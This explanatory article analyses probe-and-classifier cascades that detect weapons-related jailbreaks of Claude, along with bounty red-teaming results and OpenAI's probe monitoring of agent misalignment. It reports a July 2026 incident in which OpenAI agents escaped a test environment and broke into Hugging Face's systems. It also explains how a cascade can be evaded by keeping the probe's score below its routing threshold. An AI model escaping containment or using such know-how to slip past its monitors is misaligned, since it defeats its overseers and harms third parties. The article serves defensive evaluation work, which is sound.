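The researchers first tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They excluded exchanges from anyone whose work had been used to train a classifier. They set every detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use.

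The attack success rate was about 1.4% with the all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4. That was lower than with an external classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as low as with a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 itself. The probe was also applied to the model's answers, unlike in Google DeepMind's tests, so it could still detect an attack that had looked harmless in the prompt.

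The researchers acknowledge that 1.4% may underestimate the attack success rate, because they judged the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point. For example, a flag near the end of an answer would count as a full success for the defence even if the attacker had already read most of the instructions.

The attack success rate can understate the probe's false negative rate, because attempts that the model refused or answered badly also lower it. If only half the 7,000 attempts had produced harmful answers, a 1.4% attack success rate would mean that the probe missed 2.8% of those answers.

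Setting every threshold on the same ordinary conversations makes the comparison fairer, but it hides the fact that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests, which are harder to classify, more often than the external classifiers did. A system that relied on the probe alone might therefore wrongly refuse chemists and biologists more often.

### Why two different detectors help

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score gave a substantially lower attack success rate than either achieved alone. Averaging two external classifiers' scores helped much less, even though the classifiers differed in size.

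To find the reason, Cunningham and colleagues measured the Spearman rank correlation between detectors, which is 1 if two detectors rank the same cases identically from least to most suspicious and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers, so the probe seems to use different information.

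If two detectors each miss 10 out of 100 attacks, one attack in 100 gets past both on average when their mistakes are independent, but adding the second detector doesn't help if both miss the same 10. An attacker who rewords a request to lower one detector's score can't assume that the other's score will fall too.

The final system uses both detectors in a cascade. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

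final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The weights don't necessarily mean that the probe has more influence, since one detector's scores may vary over a wider range than the other's.

The cascade is easier to beat than a system that always runs both detectors. Suppose the classifier runs only when the probe's score is above −1, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the classifier would score a harmful exchange at 4, a probe score of −0.9 gives a final score of 0.55 × (−0.9) + 0.45 × 4 = 1.3, and the system blocks the exchange. At a probe score of −1.1, the classifier never runs and the exchange goes through. The attacker therefore has to fool the classifier only if the probe's score stays above −1.

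Anthropic guards against this by setting a low threshold for running the classifier. In production, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so a harmful exchange avoids it only by scoring lower on the probe than roughly the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic. A probe that blocked exchanges outright would be easier to evade, because its threshold would have to be much higher to avoid constant false alarms.

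A low correlation on old attacks also doesn't prove that an adaptive attacker would struggle to fool both detectors. In the example with independent mistakes, one attack in 100 still gets past both, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it. The correlation only describes how the detectors rank attacks that nobody chose for their effect on this pair. It could be low because they rank the obvious attacks differently, even if both fail badly on the same kind of attack.

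The researchers trained the probe on the same exchanges as the external classifiers, so it may share their blind spots. The probe's labels came from another constitutional classifier, based on Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier consistently gave some kind of harmful exchange a low score, the probe would have learned to do the same. The researchers found that using the original labels gave similar performance, but those labels covered the same synthetic exchanges, and a kind of attack missing from the exchanges could fool every detector trained on them.

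### Paid attackers

The red-teaming tested adaptive attackers, who could see how the system responded and revise their prompts. Participants had access to the defended model and tried to develop one jailbreak strategy that would get it to answer all eight questions about weapons. The maximum reward was $35,000.

Anthropic used language models to score each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards had provided. An answer counted as a success if it reached at least half the unprotected model's score. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight.

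An attack counts only if the model still produces the harmful output, as in Google DeepMind's tests of rewritten prompts. The GPQA results suggest that some disguises would fail this requirement.

Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work. The average of 114 attempts per hour suggests that at least some participants automated their attacks.

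The table compares the four versions. The paper doesn't give intervals, so those in the last column use the standard formula for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For example, the final system had one vulnerability in 198 thousand attempts. A count of one is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6, and dividing those limits by the number of attempts gives the interval.

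| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

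The final system has the lowest rate, about a quarter of the oldest version's. Their intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more useful. The final system received 22% of the two versions' attempts, so if both were equally easy to beat, each of their 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up there. The chance of finding one or none there would then be 15%. The improvement is plausible, but 198,000 attempts weren't enough to establish it.

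The most informative comparison for the probe is with the cascade of two exchange classifiers, because the main change was to replace a small external classifier with a probe. By the same calculation, if both versions were equally vulnerable, there would be a 51% chance of a result at least this favourable to the probe. Red-teaming therefore gives almost no evidence that the probe made the system more robust. It does suggest that the switch didn't make the system much easier to attack, even though the new system needs only an eighth as much compute to run.

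Even these calculations probably understate the uncertainty. They treat attempts as independent, although one participant might send thousands of variations on the same idea. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the oldest version to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and started giving participants example questions with their scoring lists. The examples should have helped the attackers, so they may have made the newer systems look worse than they were.

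Participants attacked the whole system rather than the probe alone. An attempt could fail because Sonnet 4.5 refused, because the probe and the classifier together gave a high final score, or because the attacker's disguise ruined the answer. The paper doesn't report how often the probe gave low scores to successful or nearly successful attacks, so a weak probe could have gone unnoticed if the model refused most attempts.

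Participants could also only send text to a hosted model. Without access to its weights, they couldn't use gradients to search for a prompt that lowers the probe's score. Bailey and colleagues' near-zero recall came from attackers who could optimise directly against a known probe. The two results are compatible, but it is still unclear how much the two kinds of attacker differ in strength.

The absence of a universal jailbreak calls for similar caution. Bounty participants also found none for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, in nearly three times as many attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found one using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic thanks the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but doesn't report their results separately for the version with the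 probe.

### A month of production traffic

Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system in shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on. If every flag had been wrong, the system would have interrupted 500 harmless requests per million.

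The paper compares this 0.05% with 0.38% for the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic first described in 2025. Its own comparison of the four versions shows a smaller reduction, because the oldest version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two versions in between refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Adding the probe saved a great deal of computation but led to slightly more refusals than the version before it.

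Most of the reduction in compute comes from the first stage. In the cascade of two exchange classifiers, a small language model processed all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. The probe does the same job with almost no added compute, and the larger classifier runs on 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%. The cascade with the probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on all traffic.

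The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now deploy cascades that start with a probe. Google DeepMind's offline tests of its Gemini cascade favoured passing about 8% of prompts to the next stage.

Production figures measure how often a detector flags traffic, but not how much harm it misses. Anthropic's system could flag 0.05% of traffic whether it caught nearly every attack or only half of them. Researchers know which cases in a labelled test set are harmful, but nobody looks at most of the real exchanges that a probe passes, so its misses go unrecorded.

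### OpenAI's random checks

OpenAI uses random checks to look for such misses in a system that monitors its models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring, starting with activation probes. The probes look for signs of misbehaviour by an AI agent, such as deceiving people or taking unauthorised actions, rather than for users who want forbidden help. A language model then reviews suspicious activity, and further automated investigations follow before a person gets involved.

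NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. OpenAI also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The reviewer checks OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly, without relying on the probes.

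The random sample makes it possible to estimate the false negative rate. Suppose the probes flag 100,000 of a million records of agent activity, and 420 of the flagged records turn out to be real cases. The reviewer also checks a random 5% of the other 900,000 records, or 45,000, and finds 9 real cases. Since the sample covers one in 20 unflagged records, the probes probably missed around 180 cases in total. Their estimated recall is 420 / (420 + 180) = 70%.

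With only 9 cases in the sample, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 340, which puts the recall between 55% and 84%. Even from this rough estimate, the developer could conclude that the probes needed work. The sample has to be random for the calculation to hold. If the reviewer checked only the records just below the probes' threshold, it would probably find more real cases for the same effort, but it would never check a case that the probes had confidently classified as harmless. Attackers aim for those cases, and in a cascade no other detector examines them.

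A 5% sample can still leave out rare misses. If the probes missed 10 cases, there is about a 60% chance that the sample would contain none of them (0.95^10). The calculated recall would also be too high if an agent's misbehaviour fooled both the probes and the reviewer, because the reviewer would count it as harmless. A developer could reduce that problem by having people check part of the sample, though people can also miss well-hidden misbehaviour.

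Sampling offers some protection as well as measurement. An attacker who could reliably fool the probes would still face a one-in-twenty chance of review on each attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one review would be 64%. Sampling helps the defender most when an attack takes many tries or when a single discovery lets the developer block all similar attempts.

OpenAI also replayed recorded behaviour from a July 2026 incident through its current monitors. In that incident, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result. A replay is also a static test, because recorded agents can't adapt to a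 new monitor, and an alert from the whole system doesn't show how much the probes contributed.
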